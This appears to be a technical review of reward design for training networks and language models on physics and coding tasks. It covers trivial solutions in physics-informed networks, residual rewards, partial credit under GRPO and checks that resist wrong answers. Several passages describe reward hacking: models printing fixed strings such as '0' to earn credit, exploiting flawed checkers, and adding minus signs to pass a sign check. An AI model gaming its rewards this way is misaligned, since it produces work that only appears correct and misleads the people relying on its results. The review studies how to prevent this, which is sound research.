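Researchers have studied this problem most closely in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN takes a position and a time and returns the value of the solution there. Training minimises the sum of the mean squared residual at a set of sample points and the errors on the initial and boundary data. This isn't reinforcement learning, but a low residual plays the same role as a high proxy reward.

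Training a network to satisfy an equation can work well with very little data. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial, trained a network on an equation whose only independent variable is time, using 30 sample points and a heavy weight on the starting value. The network learned the starting value in the first 14 per cent of training and then reduced the equation's residual. The total loss fell from 12 to about 0.000006.

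Including the initial condition in the loss doesn't always prevent a trivial solution. In an example from *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021), the prediction starts at the correct initial state and quickly decays to zero, which satisfies the equation. The residual must be large somewhere during the decay, but presumably few sample points fall there.

*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) offers an explanation for why a network can reduce an equation's residual without reaching the correct solution. The correct solution has to spread inwards from the initial and boundary points. If interior points settle on a trivial solution first, they pull their neighbours towards it. In the paper's test on an equation for a pattern carried along at a speed of 50, the residual fell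 steadily during training while the error stayed high.

The starting point of training also matters. *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the output of a wide, randomly initialised network is almost flat. A constant satisfies the heat equation, the wave equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow without external forces, so training on these equations starts close to a wrong solution that the check accepts. A language model whose base policy already makes a particular mistake is in a similar position.

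For some equations, wrong solutions can pass the check even when the boundary data is complete. One example is |du/dx| = 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The usual solution is 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer end. But |x| − 1 and any number of zigzags also satisfy the boundary conditions and have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at their kinks. Random sample points almost never land exactly on a kink, so a check at those points almost always accepts these functions too.

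*Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) trained networks on an equation of this type. With the ordinary residual, the networks learned a spurious solution under all three sampling schemes. Adding points where the residual was high left the error at 0.50. A modified residual, which compares values at points a small distance apart and so detects the kink, reduced the error to 0.04 with the same sampling method.

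A bad solution can also have a lower residual than a good one. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025) trained a network on an equation whose solution determines how a controller acts. The network's largest sampled residual was 0.2, but the resulting controller scored −10.2, worse than the −8.1 of random control. A near-optimal solution had a residual of 29 over the same region. The paper explains that the sample points may have included too few of the states to which the network's controller steered the system.

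A test is weaker still if the network can influence what the test measures. Some methods require only that weighted averages of the residual be zero, with weights that depend on the network's internal functions. A network can then pass by learning functions that make the averages zero. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) constructs a case with infinitely many trivial solutions of this kind, and *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) reports that networks can converge to them. Fixing the weighting functions in advance avoids this problem.

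### Rewarding a small residual

Residuals have since become rewards for generative models. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator on clips of falling, thrown and sliding objects. Each object has a constant acceleration, so its velocities in three successive frames should satisfy

v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1) = 0.

They estimated velocities from the movement of pixels and penalised the square of the left-hand side. This penalty is zero for an object that never moves and for a video with no object. When they trained the model on this penalty alone, velocities fell to zero and objects vanished. Adding a second penalty for differences between the visual features of the generated video and those of a simulated one prevented this.

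The average scores showed little sign of the problem. Five measures of accuracy improved on the starting model by an average of 8.1 per cent without the second term and 9.75 per cent with it. The error in acceleration fell more without the term, by 24 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIRF*, made the residual the whole reward. They fine-tuned diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise in steps, to produce physical fields such as the pressure in a porous material. The reward for a finished sample x is

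r(x) = −‖R(x)‖².

A program can differentiate this formula, so training follows its gradient back through the generation steps and doesn't need to compare groups of samples.

The model generates both the problem and its solution. For fluid in a porous material (Darcy flow), a sample contains the pressure and the material's permeability. For the Poisson equation, ∇²u = a, it contains u and a. Setting u and a to zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the boundary condition, and would get the highest possible reward.

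Yuan and colleagues keep the samples realistic by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model. They start from a model trained on simulated fields and update only the layers that handle fine detail. The residual at a grid point usually depends on nearby points, so these layers can reduce it while the frozen layers preserve the overall layout. They also keep the weights near their original values by stopping early and averaging weights during fine-tuning. This has the same purpose as a KL penalty but doesn't require running the base model alongside the new one.

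Removing these limits produced reward hacking. When they updated all the layers in a long run on Darcy flow, empty patches appeared in the permeability field. On a turbulent flow, training without the limit on the weights gave the lowest residual of the versions they compared but distorted the pattern of swirls.

With the limits in place, the mean squared residuals after 80 generation steps were:

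| Equation | Training data | Base model | PIRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0106 | 0.201 | 0.0017 |
| Darcy flow | 16.44 | 18.34 | 1.29 |
| Helmholtz | 1.10 | 2.88 | 0.17 |
| Poisson | 1.20 | 4.84 | 0.19 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 14.00 | 206.16 | 19.28 |

On four of the five equations, the samples have a lower residual than the simulations used to train the base model. This is weak evidence that the samples are more accurate, though Yuan and colleagues present it as surpassing a gold standard. For the Helmholtz and Poisson data, they multiplied each numerical solution by another function to make it zero at the boundary, and the product generally no longer satisfies the equation. The residual is also what training optimised. Their only other test of quality was to inspect the samples by eye for plausibility and variety.

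### Comparing the residual with a reference

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (RLVP), trained language models to write programs that solve differential equations. The reward compares each program's output û with a hidden reference solution u*, which comes from a numerical solver or an exact formula. It is a product of three factors:

R = V · R_traj · R_phys.

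V is a gate, which a program passes if it runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape. The other two factors are

R_traj = exp(−E/0.05), where E = ‖û − u*‖ / ‖u*‖,

R_phys = exp(−D/2), where D = |ρ(û) − ρ(u*)| / ρ(u*).

E is the relative error of the solution, and ρ is the overall size of a solution's residual. (The formulas here omit tiny constants in the denominators.) Each exponential equals the probability of passing a test whose tolerance varies at random. The tolerance averages 5 per cent for the error and 200 per cent for the difference in residual, so the residual factor is much more lenient.

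For the heat equation, three possible outputs would score as follows:

| Output | E | D | R_traj | R_phys | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% error and twice the reference's residual | 0.05 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.61 | 0.000000001 |

Because D uses an absolute difference, an unnaturally small residual lowers the reward, by up to 39 per cent. A program more accurate than the reference can therefore lose reward too. The residual factor still gives 0.61 to an output of zeros, but the comparison with the reference solution leaves that output with no reward.

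The models, versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, first learned from 71 standard solution methods for eight kinds of equation. They then trained with GRPO. To test the reward, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the validity gate alone and with V · R_traj. A program succeeds if its error, as a share of the solution's range, is at most 1 per cent. The last row of the table comes from their main results, for the same model with the complete reward:

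| Reward | Trained equations: success in one try / eight tries | Trained equations: median best error | New equations: success in one try / eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 58% / 76% | 0.0010 | 3% / 21% |
| V · R_traj | 71% / 84% | 0.00062 | 10% / 33% |
| V · R_traj · R_phys | 68% / 83% | 0.00061 | 11% / 57% |

The accuracy factor raised success on the trained equations by 8 to 13 percentage points and lowered the median error by 38 per cent. These gains don't measure the effect of the residual factor, which neither of the first two runs included. Adding it made almost no difference on the trained equations. Success in eight tries on new equations was much higher with it, but the paper doesn't present this as a controlled comparison, so another difference between the runs could have caused the increase.

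Cai and colleagues report no run without the reference solutions. They mention a version of the residual factor that uses ρ(û) alone, but give no results for it. If that version were the only reward besides the gate, and the checker ignored initial and boundary data, a program could get the full reward on six of the eight trained equations by returning suitable constants. Constants would generally fail only on Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include external sources or forces.

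It is less clear whether a model would learn to do this. The validity gate also accepts an array of zeros, yet the model trained on the gate alone still solved 58 per cent of the trained cases in one try. Supervised training had already taught it to write real solvers, and any real solver that runs earns the full reward from the gate, so returning zeros would not have raised its reward.

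## How partial credit for passing checks trains wrong answers

With partial credit, an output earns some reward for passing a check even if its final answer is wrong. Passing a gate earns no reward, so a system like SymbolicLM gives a wrong formula nothing for having consistent units. Designers add partial credit because a 0/1 reward carries little information about a long solution. A wrong answer to a physics problem may still contain valid equations, and a program can look for signs of them.

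*Physics-R1* trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads images and text, on 2,268 physics problems. The first run used a 0/1 reward for the final answer, and the second used a "dense" reward that also gives credit for other features of the solution.

### What the dense reward tests

Both rewards use the same checker for the final answer. The model has to put its answer in a typeset box, and the program reads only the last box. It accepts the right multiple-choice letter, a number within 1 per cent of the reference, or an algebraically equivalent expression. The dense reward adds four terms to this result:

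| Term | Value | What the program tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The boxed answer matches the reference |
| Format | +0.10 | The box is not empty |
| Dimensional consistency | +0.15 | The solution mentions at least one unit, and a symbolic-algebra library recognises every unit found |
| Symbolic form | +0.20 | The library can parse the numerator and denominator of at least one typeset fraction |
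| Conservation | −0.25 | The final answer differs by more than 5 per cent from the value that would balance the stored totals |

The program then limits the sum to between −1 and 1.

These terms test less than their names suggest. The dimensional term checks units only by parsing them and doesn't compare dimensions. The symbolic term doesn't test whether an equation is true or relevant. A model that writes kinetic energy as ½mv² earns the full 0.20 for the fraction ½, even if the problem has nothing to do with energy.

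The conservation term comes closer to measuring what its name suggests, but it doesn't examine the solution's equations either. Some problems are annotated with quantities that enter and leave a balance of energy or momentum. For these problems only, the program calculates the missing quantity and compares it with the final answer. The term is effectively another check of the answer, with a looser tolerance.

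Because the program limits the reward to 1, nearly all of the partial credit that affects training goes to wrong answers. A correct answer in a box already scores 1.10 before the limit, so bonuses for units and fractions can't raise its reward unless they offset a conservation penalty. A wrong answer scores far below the limit, so it keeps its bonuses, up to 0.45.

### A group of eight answers

*Physics-R1* illustrates the two rewards with eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 19.6 newtons. Four answers are correct and four are wrong:

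| Final answer | Features of the solution | 0/1 reward | Dense reward | Advantage, 0/1 | Advantage, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four answers) | Various | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | Box, units, fraction | 0 | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 19.8 | Box, units | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.96 |
| 42.0 | Box, fraction | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.83 |
| None | No box, rambling text | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.59 |

The dense rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.392, which gives the advantages in the last column. The paper prints slightly different values (+1.04 for the correct answers and −0.55, −1.00, −0.93 and −1.69 for the others), but these values don't follow from its rewards.

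Every wrong answer still has a negative advantage here, but the dense reward discourages the best-formatted one less than half as strongly as the 0/1 reward does. It also ranks the wrong answers badly. The answer 19.8 comes from an arithmetic slip and narrowly misses the 1 per cent tolerance, while 42.0 is more than twice the correct value. Yet training discourages 19.8 about twice as strongly as the fully formatted 42.0, because the solution for 19.8 contains no fraction.

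Group-normalised advantages have a variance of 1 whenever the rewards differ at all. (The paper credits the 0/1 reward with maximising this variance, but any reward does so.) The choice of reward only affects which differences between answers make up the variance. With the 0/1 reward, all of it comes from the difference between correct and wrong answers. With the dense reward, about 9 per cent comes from differences among the four wrong answers. That share grows as correct answers become rarer, and would be 27 per cent with one correct answer and seven wrong ones whose scores have the same mean and spread.

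### When every answer is wrong

If no answer in the group is correct, ranking wrong answers is all that the dense reward can do. The 0/1 reward does nothing in this case. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with a 0/1 reward, the strength of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards,

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where G is the number of answers and k the number of correct ones. For eight answers, σ is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is correct and 0 if none is.

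Suppose the four wrong answers in the example form a group of their own. Their dense rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.162, and the advantages become:

| Final answer | Dense reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | +1.23 |
| 19.8, with units | 0.25 | 0 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| None | 0 | −1.54 |

Training now makes both solutions that lead to 42.0 more likely. The better-formatted one gets a larger advantage than the +1 that a correct answer gets under the 0/1 reward when half the group is correct.

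Making the bonuses smaller doesn't solve this problem, because normalisation scales up whatever reward differences exist in a group of wrong answers. Dividing every bonus by 100 would leave the advantages in this group almost unchanged. Small bonuses are harmless when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, because the reward difference of 1 between them is much larger than the bonuses.

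Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard problems. *Physics-R1* samples 16 answers per problem, and a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will get all 16 wrong 44 per cent of the time. The project removed the problems that the base model always or never solved, about 22 per cent of the total, but the hard problems that remain can still produce all-wrong groups.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose subtracting from each reward either the group's mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is larger. With a threshold of 1, the four wrong answers would get −0.55, −0.75, −0.70 and −1.00 before any scaling, so training would discourage all of them, though it would discourage the best-formatted one least. Garg and colleagues tested the method on a model that rated pairs of candidate answers to coding or mathematics problems. When trained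 on one kind of problem, the model did better on the other kind with this method than with GRPO.

Partial credit can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) proves this for rewards that combine correctness with other terms. In *Physics-R1*, it could happen if a problem had a mistaken conservation annotation. Suppose all eight answers to such a problem are correct but incur the penalty. Answers with units or a fraction have enough bonus to keep their reward at 1, but a bare boxed answer drops to 0.85. If seven answers score 1 and one scores 0.85, the lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

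*Physics-R1* found that the dense reward changed the order of two answers in the same group for 14.3 per cent of pairs. In 87 per cent of these pairs, both answers were wrong. No wrong answer can outscore a correct one under the formula, so the other 13 per cent were presumably pairs of correct answers whose scores differed because of the conservation penalty.

### Results on physics benchmarks

The project compared the two rewards after 60 training steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the open-ended answers, and for problems with several parts, every part had to be right. The scores are percentages:

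| Benchmark | Base model | 0/1 reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| PhyX, 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 73.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| PhyX, 3,000 multiple-choice questions | 74.4 | 76.9 | 77.5 |

The 0/1 reward beat the dense reward by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points on three of the four open-ended benchmarks. The dense reward was slightly ahead on the fourth and on multiple choice. It also improved on the base model everywhere except PhysReason. That improvement isn't surprising, because the dense reward includes the same term for correct answers as the 0/1 reward.

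Part of the improvement from the 0/1 reward came from better formatting. An inspection of 30 PhysOlym-A problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right found that the base model repeatedly failed to give a boxed answer. The 0/1 reward corrects this because an answer outside a box can't score. The separate bonus for a box therefore rewarded wrong answers for meeting a requirement that the 0/1 reward already enforced.

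This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, which compares only one run per reward, with the same random seed. Two more runs with the 0/1 reward scored 43.1 and 43.4 on PhysReason, about 11 points above the run in the table. Chance differences between runs can therefore exceed the 8.9-point gap between the rewards. The other two gaps are more convincing. On OlympiadBench, the gap is 4.9 points and the three 0/1 runs span 2.7. On PhysOlym-A, the gap is 6.4 points and the runs span about 3. But the dense reward has only one run, so how much its scores vary between runs is unknown.

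The result also depends on the judge. When Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, judged the same answers with the same instructions, the dense reward came out ahead on both benchmarks with scores for the two versions:

| Benchmark | Judge | 0/1 reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysReason | Qwen3-32B | 51.9 | 53.5 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
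| PhysUniBench, open-ended | Qwen3-32B | 52.5 | 56.1 |

*Physics-R1* attributes the dense model's 30-point rise on PhysReason to a lenient judge accepting well-formatted near misses. That may be part of the explanation, but the base model rose by 25 points under the lenient judge and a larger Qwen model rose by 37, and neither was trained on the dense reward. The project did not publish a second judgement of the dense model on the two olympiad benchmarks, where the 0/1 reward's lead is otherwise most credible.

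The project also didn't test the four additional terms separately, so the harm could come from the credit for fractions, the credit for units or a combination of the two. The worked example shows how such credit could train wrong answers, but the benchmark scores don't show that this mechanism caused the whole difference.

### A physics rubric scored by a language model

The credit in *Physics-R1* is especially easy to earn. The unit score in the experiments by Lilienthal and colleagues belonged to a more careful reward, a rubric in which a language model also scored correctness, the physical principle and the derivation. Apart from small penalties for length and missing reasoning, the reward was

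0.50 × correctness + 0.15 × principle + 0.10 × unit + 0.15 × reasoning + 0.08 × format.

The comparison reward added a judge's score for the answer to a score for using the required format. Lilienthal and colleagues trained Gemma 4 and Molmo 2 on about 2,000 open-ended problems from PhyX, with eight answers per group and three runs per reward. A different language model, which had played no part in training, then scored the results. These are the average percentages correct on PhyX and on PhyX combined with two other sets of physics questions:

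| Reward | Gemma 4: PhyX | Gemma 4: all | Molmo 2: PhyX | Molmo 2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Format only | 7.1 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Format and answer | 18.3 | 20.9 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Full rubric | 17.8 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Training with the rubric made little difference to Gemma 4. Molmo 2 did worse on average with this training than with none, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation on PhyX of 4.3 points, almost as large as the mean.

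The training logs show that much of the rubric's signal came from terms other than correctness. A correctness-only reward would have distinguished between answers in 28 per cent of Molmo 2's groups and 39 per cent of Gemma 4's, while the full rubric did so in 89 and 95 per cent. By this measure, partial credit worked very well, because it supplied a signal for most of the groups that otherwise had none.

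The signal was a poor guide to correct answers, though. Among answers in the required format that earned credit for the principle, only 8 per cent of Molmo 2's and 19 per cent of Gemma 4's were correct. Within groups, the principle score correlated with correctness at 0.26 for Molmo 2 and 0.42 for Gemma 4. The principle and unit terms together accounted for 28 per cent of the within-group variance in rewards for Molmo 2 and 19 per cent for Gemma 4.

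The reasoning term correlated much better with correctness, at 0.64 and 0.72. This was partly because the judge was instructed not to give full marks for correctness when the reasoning was wrong. Even with this term, the rubric did no better than the simpler reward.

The simpler reward also gives partial credit. Each required section in the output earns some, and the judge can give half marks for an approximately correct answer. But once all eight answers contain every section, they all get the same format credit, so it no longer affects training. The principle and unit bonuses kept affecting training for longer, because most answers earned them but some still didn't.

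Another experiment by Lilienthal and colleagues shows that a bonus with almost no relation to quality can reduce accuracy. They gave Molmo 2 an extra reward based on which parts of the image the model attended to while writing. Accuracy across all the questions was 11.5 per cent with this bonus and 10.7 per cent without it. When they added random noise to the attention map before calculating the bonus, accuracy fell to 6.6 per cent at the lowest noise level and 4.8 per cent at the highest.

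When all eight answers have the same correctness score, normalisation enlarges the random differences between their bonuses into full-sized advantages. This probably explains at least part of the damage, even though random bonuses might be expected to cancel out over many answers.

### When partial credit helps

The best argument for partial credit is that a 0/1 reward can't teach a model anything about a task it never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied such a case in programming, where no sampled program passed all the tests and rewarding only full passes failed. The paper then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. The reward rose at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test.

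Partial credit did work as a warm-up. It trained the model until it occasionally passed every check, though still less than 1 per cent of the time. Training then switched to the 0/1 reward. After a period of exploration, the model abruptly found the strategy that the tasks required, and training reinforced it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of why training can stall if the partial credit stays in place. They analyse a simplified policy in which each output has a score, and a higher score makes the output more probable. If the outputs have no features in common, training changes the score of output y at the rate

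π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Rare outputs gain slowly even when their rewards are high.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1 per cent of the time, a well-formatted wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and another wrong answer the rest of the time. If these earn rewards of 1, 0.45 and 0, the average reward V is 0.145. The correct answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.855 = 0.0086, while the well-formatted wrong answer's score rises at 0.30 × 0.305 = 0.092, nearly 11 times as fast. With a 0/1 reward, only the correct answer's score would rise.

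Shang and colleagues prove that training can remain near such a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. Giving that output a low reward can therefore speed up learning, even if it deserves some credit. They conclude that partial credit can be harmful when the base policy produces partly correct outputs noticeably more often than fully correct ones. This is the case for most hard problems, which are also where designers want partial credit. Designers can get around this conflict by withdrawing the credit after a warm-up.

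The warm-up itself works only if rewarding wrong answers makes correct ones more likely. In the more general version of the theory, outputs do share features, and the score of a correct answer y changes at the rate

Σ π(z) × (r(z) − V) × similarity(z, y),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. A group with no correct answer can teach the model about correct ones only through the similarity term. Partial credit then helps if the wrong answers with the most credit are also the ones most similar to a correct solution.

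The example from *Physics-R1* fails this test. The solution that ends in 19.8 newtons is presumably the closest to a correct one, because its error is an arithmetic slip. Yet in the group of four wrong answers, its advantage is 0, while the well-formatted 42.0 gets +1.23.

Rewarding the share of tests passed has a similar weakness, even though it looks like a much better measure of progress. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a 0/1 reward across three base models and two training algorithms. Partial credit sped up early learning in the main setting, but the advantage faded. By the end, the success rate in one attempt ranged from 0.3 percentage points higher with partial credit to 2.2 points lower. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons.

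Li and colleagues found that the share of tests passed is an unreliable measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program that can never handle the large cases may pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct program with one small bug may fail most of them. When no program in a group passed every test, the updates from partly successful programs pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

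Partial credit didn't help much with the hardest tasks either. In the main setting, the model trained with partial credit and the one trained with the 0/1 reward had the same result on 97 per cent of the training tasks. Only the partial-credit model solved 45 tasks, only the 0/1 model solved 52, and neither solved 774. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then switching to the 0/1 reward also gave no significant advantage. The partial-credit warm-up in *RL Grokking Recipe* may have worked because its tasks came from one family and shared a strategy that partly successful programs could approach.

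The model must also be unable to earn partial credit without trying to solve the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in Lua, a scripting language, and gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward for correct programs. The model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It ended up writing fewer correct programs than a comparable model trained without partial credit.

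*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) guards against a similar trick. Its programs earn credit for steps such as loading the data and training a model, and print statements show which steps have run. A separate copy of the language model inserts these statements, because if the model in training wrote them, it could print "loaded data" without loading anything. In *Physics-R1*, by contrast, the model in training writes the units and fractions that earn the credit.

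More informative credit can help. *FLARE* (2026) supplemented the pass/fail result on coding tasks with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses an agent's work in progress. With the same starting model and number of attempts, the combined reward did better than pass/fail alone on all four benchmarks, by 2.8 percentage points on one of them.

Credit can also be informative but take too much computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored each step of a solution by generating continuations from it, which tied the credit directly to the chance of reaching a correct answer. The method beat standard GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of all the text generated, and with equal training time the method finished 7.8 percentage points behind standard GRPO.

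Informative partial credit is easier to give in physics, because a program can check for more than the presence of units and fractions. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues improved results with dense physics rewards, using checks that are harder to pass with a wrong answer.

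## Checks that are harder to satisfy with a wrong answer

The unit and fraction terms in *Physics-R1* apply the same test to every problem, so a model can learn to pass them without using the question. Designers can make a check harder to pass with a wrong answer by tying it to the particular problem, running the solution instead of reading it, or changing the inputs and running it again. They can also add a second check that catches errors the first one misses.

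### Binding, running and perturbing

In the sliding-block problem, a bound check substitutes the answer into the applicable law, ½v² = gh. The right side is 49 m²/s², but an answer of 7.0 m/s makes the left side 24.5 m²/s². The check therefore catches the missing factor of √2, which a unit check would miss. As with any conservation check, someone first has to establish that energy is conserved here.

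If a model writes its solution as a program, the checker can run it and test the numbers it produces. This catches a model that states the right law but calculates with a different equation.

The checker can also run the program with other inputs, which makes a perturbation test possible. Raising the height by 10 per cent, from 5 to 5.5 metres, should raise the speed by 4.9 per cent, because speed grows with the square root of height. The results for five programs are:

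| Program | Every equation homogeneous | Speed rises by 4.9% | Within 5% of 9.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = √(2gh) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| v = √(gh) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| v = 2h | Fail | Fail (10%) | Pass |
| v = gh | Fail | Fail (10%) | Fail |
| Prints "9.9 m/s" | Pass | Fail (0%) | Pass |

The perturbation test catches the memorised number, but it agrees with the unit check on all four formulas. Speed, height and g form a single dimensionless group, so every formula with consistent units has the form C√(gh) and scales correctly with height. The test adds more to the unit check when a problem has more than one dimensionless group. For example, if a projectile is launched at 60 degrees, a steeper launch should shorten the range, but the wrong formula with sin(θ) gives a longer one.

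Helff and colleagues repaired the checker for their train puzzles with a perturbation test. The new checker renames every train and car, keeps attributes such as colour, and applies the model's rule to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of train names fails because the names no longer occur. The test also catches an answer from GPT-5 that had the form of a rule but identified the trains by the names of individual cars.

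With the original checker, the gap between the model's reward and its score on renamed puzzles reached about 3.5 points out of 10 after about 500 training steps. In an otherwise identical run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. However, renaming only exposes solutions that depend on names, so a rule that listed the full description of each eastbound train would probably still pass.

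### Combining two checks

Suppose two checks each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers, or 100 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the second check accepts 10 of the 100 wrong answers that pass the first, so 1 per cent of all wrong answers pass both. If both checks miss the same errors, all 100 pass and the rate stays at 10 per cent. If they never miss the same error, no wrong answer passes both.

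Wrong answers pass both of these checks at a rate of 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the checks' verdicts on wrong answers. A correlation of 0.3 raises the rate from 1 to 3.7 per cent. Physics checks tend to be correlated because tests of units and scaling both miss errors in numerical factors. Requiring both checks also adds false rejects. If each check rejects 5 per cent of correct answers, the pair rejects between 5 and 10 per cent.

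Two checks are less likely to miss the same errors if they work in very different ways. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. They multiplied the checker's score by the score of a second network, which learned during training to distinguish human solutions from the model's. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent with little reward hacking. A model trained on the flawed checker alone ended up exploiting it.

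### Bonuses and gates

A designer who has an answer check and wants to add another check can combine them in at least three ways. With a weight of 1 for each check, the rewards are:

| Output | Sum of both checks | Extra check as a gate | Bonus for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, passes the extra check | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right answer, fails the extra check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, passes the extra check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
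| Wrong answer, fails the extra check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SymbolicLM uses its dimensional check as a gate, and RLVP does the same with its validity check. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which trained a model to play chess, also uses legality as a gate. An illegal move gets the minimum score, and a legal move is scored only on its quality.

The sum is the risky choice because it pays as much for the extra check as for the right answer. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model that can pursue either reward. Pursuing the easy reward always earns it, and also produces a correct answer with probability η. Pursuing correctness earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't, it still produces a correct answer with probability ρ. The expected sums then differ by

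(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

in favour of the easy reward, so it wins unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy earns 1.10 and the correct one 1.01, even though the correct one succeeds 91 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO converges to the easy strategy from any starting point. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, the expected rewards become 0.20 and 1.01, and training converges to the correct strategy.

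In one of their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for brevity added to its reward for correct mathematics solved 22 per cent of problems in four attempts. When only correct answers could earn the brevity reward, it solved 58 per cent, and its responses were 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone. In another experiment, a model learned to pass a check of its final answer's sign by putting a minus sign on the answer. Lowering the weight of the extra reward delayed such failures but didn't prevent them, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

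*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, recommends a smoother version of the same rule. This version multiplies the extra rewards by a factor that is near zero for wrong answers and grows as answers improve.

If a gate wrongly rejects an answer, that answer loses its whole reward, and a group in which every answer is wrong still gives no training signal. Abrupt thresholds can also make training unstable when the main reward is a graded score. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), variants that rewarded short responses only above a score threshold performed worse than a smooth product and produced responses that were too short.

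*VeriGate* (2026) uses the answer check when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a model's scores for individual steps only when every answer fails the check. The groups where every answer fails are the ones that need partial credit, but they are also where poor partial credit does the most harm, as the *Physics-R1* example showed.

### RLAWM: tests built for each problem

Reinforcement Learning with Axiomatic World Modeling (RLAWM), a method from Yang and colleagues, addresses "modelling drift", in which a model changes the problem to suit its solution. In one example, a charged ball slides along a horizontal rail and then up a quarter-circle arc of radius R through an electric field. The base model wrote that the ends of the horizontal rail differ in height by R, and so got a negative value for the square of the speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove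 the contradiction.

RLAWM requires the model to describe the problem before solving it. This modelling block lists the objects, the constraints, the governing equations and a plan, and names a representation such as a timeline. GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters stay fixed, extracts three kinds of facts from the block:

- which law applies to which quantity
- which shared quantity connects two equations
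- which assumptions each law needs

It extracts the same kinds of facts from a reference description, and the two lists are compared. If the model's output contains five facts, and four of them match a reference list of eight, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines these as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. The modelling reward R_M is the average F1 score over the three kinds of facts.

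The model then writes its solution as pseudocode. A small language model translates this into Python and renames the variables to match the checker's. The checker runs the program and applies an average of 7.34 tests. Some test whether the program's values obey physical laws, some test whether the values agree with each other, and some change an input and run the program again. The solving reward R_S is the share of tests passed.

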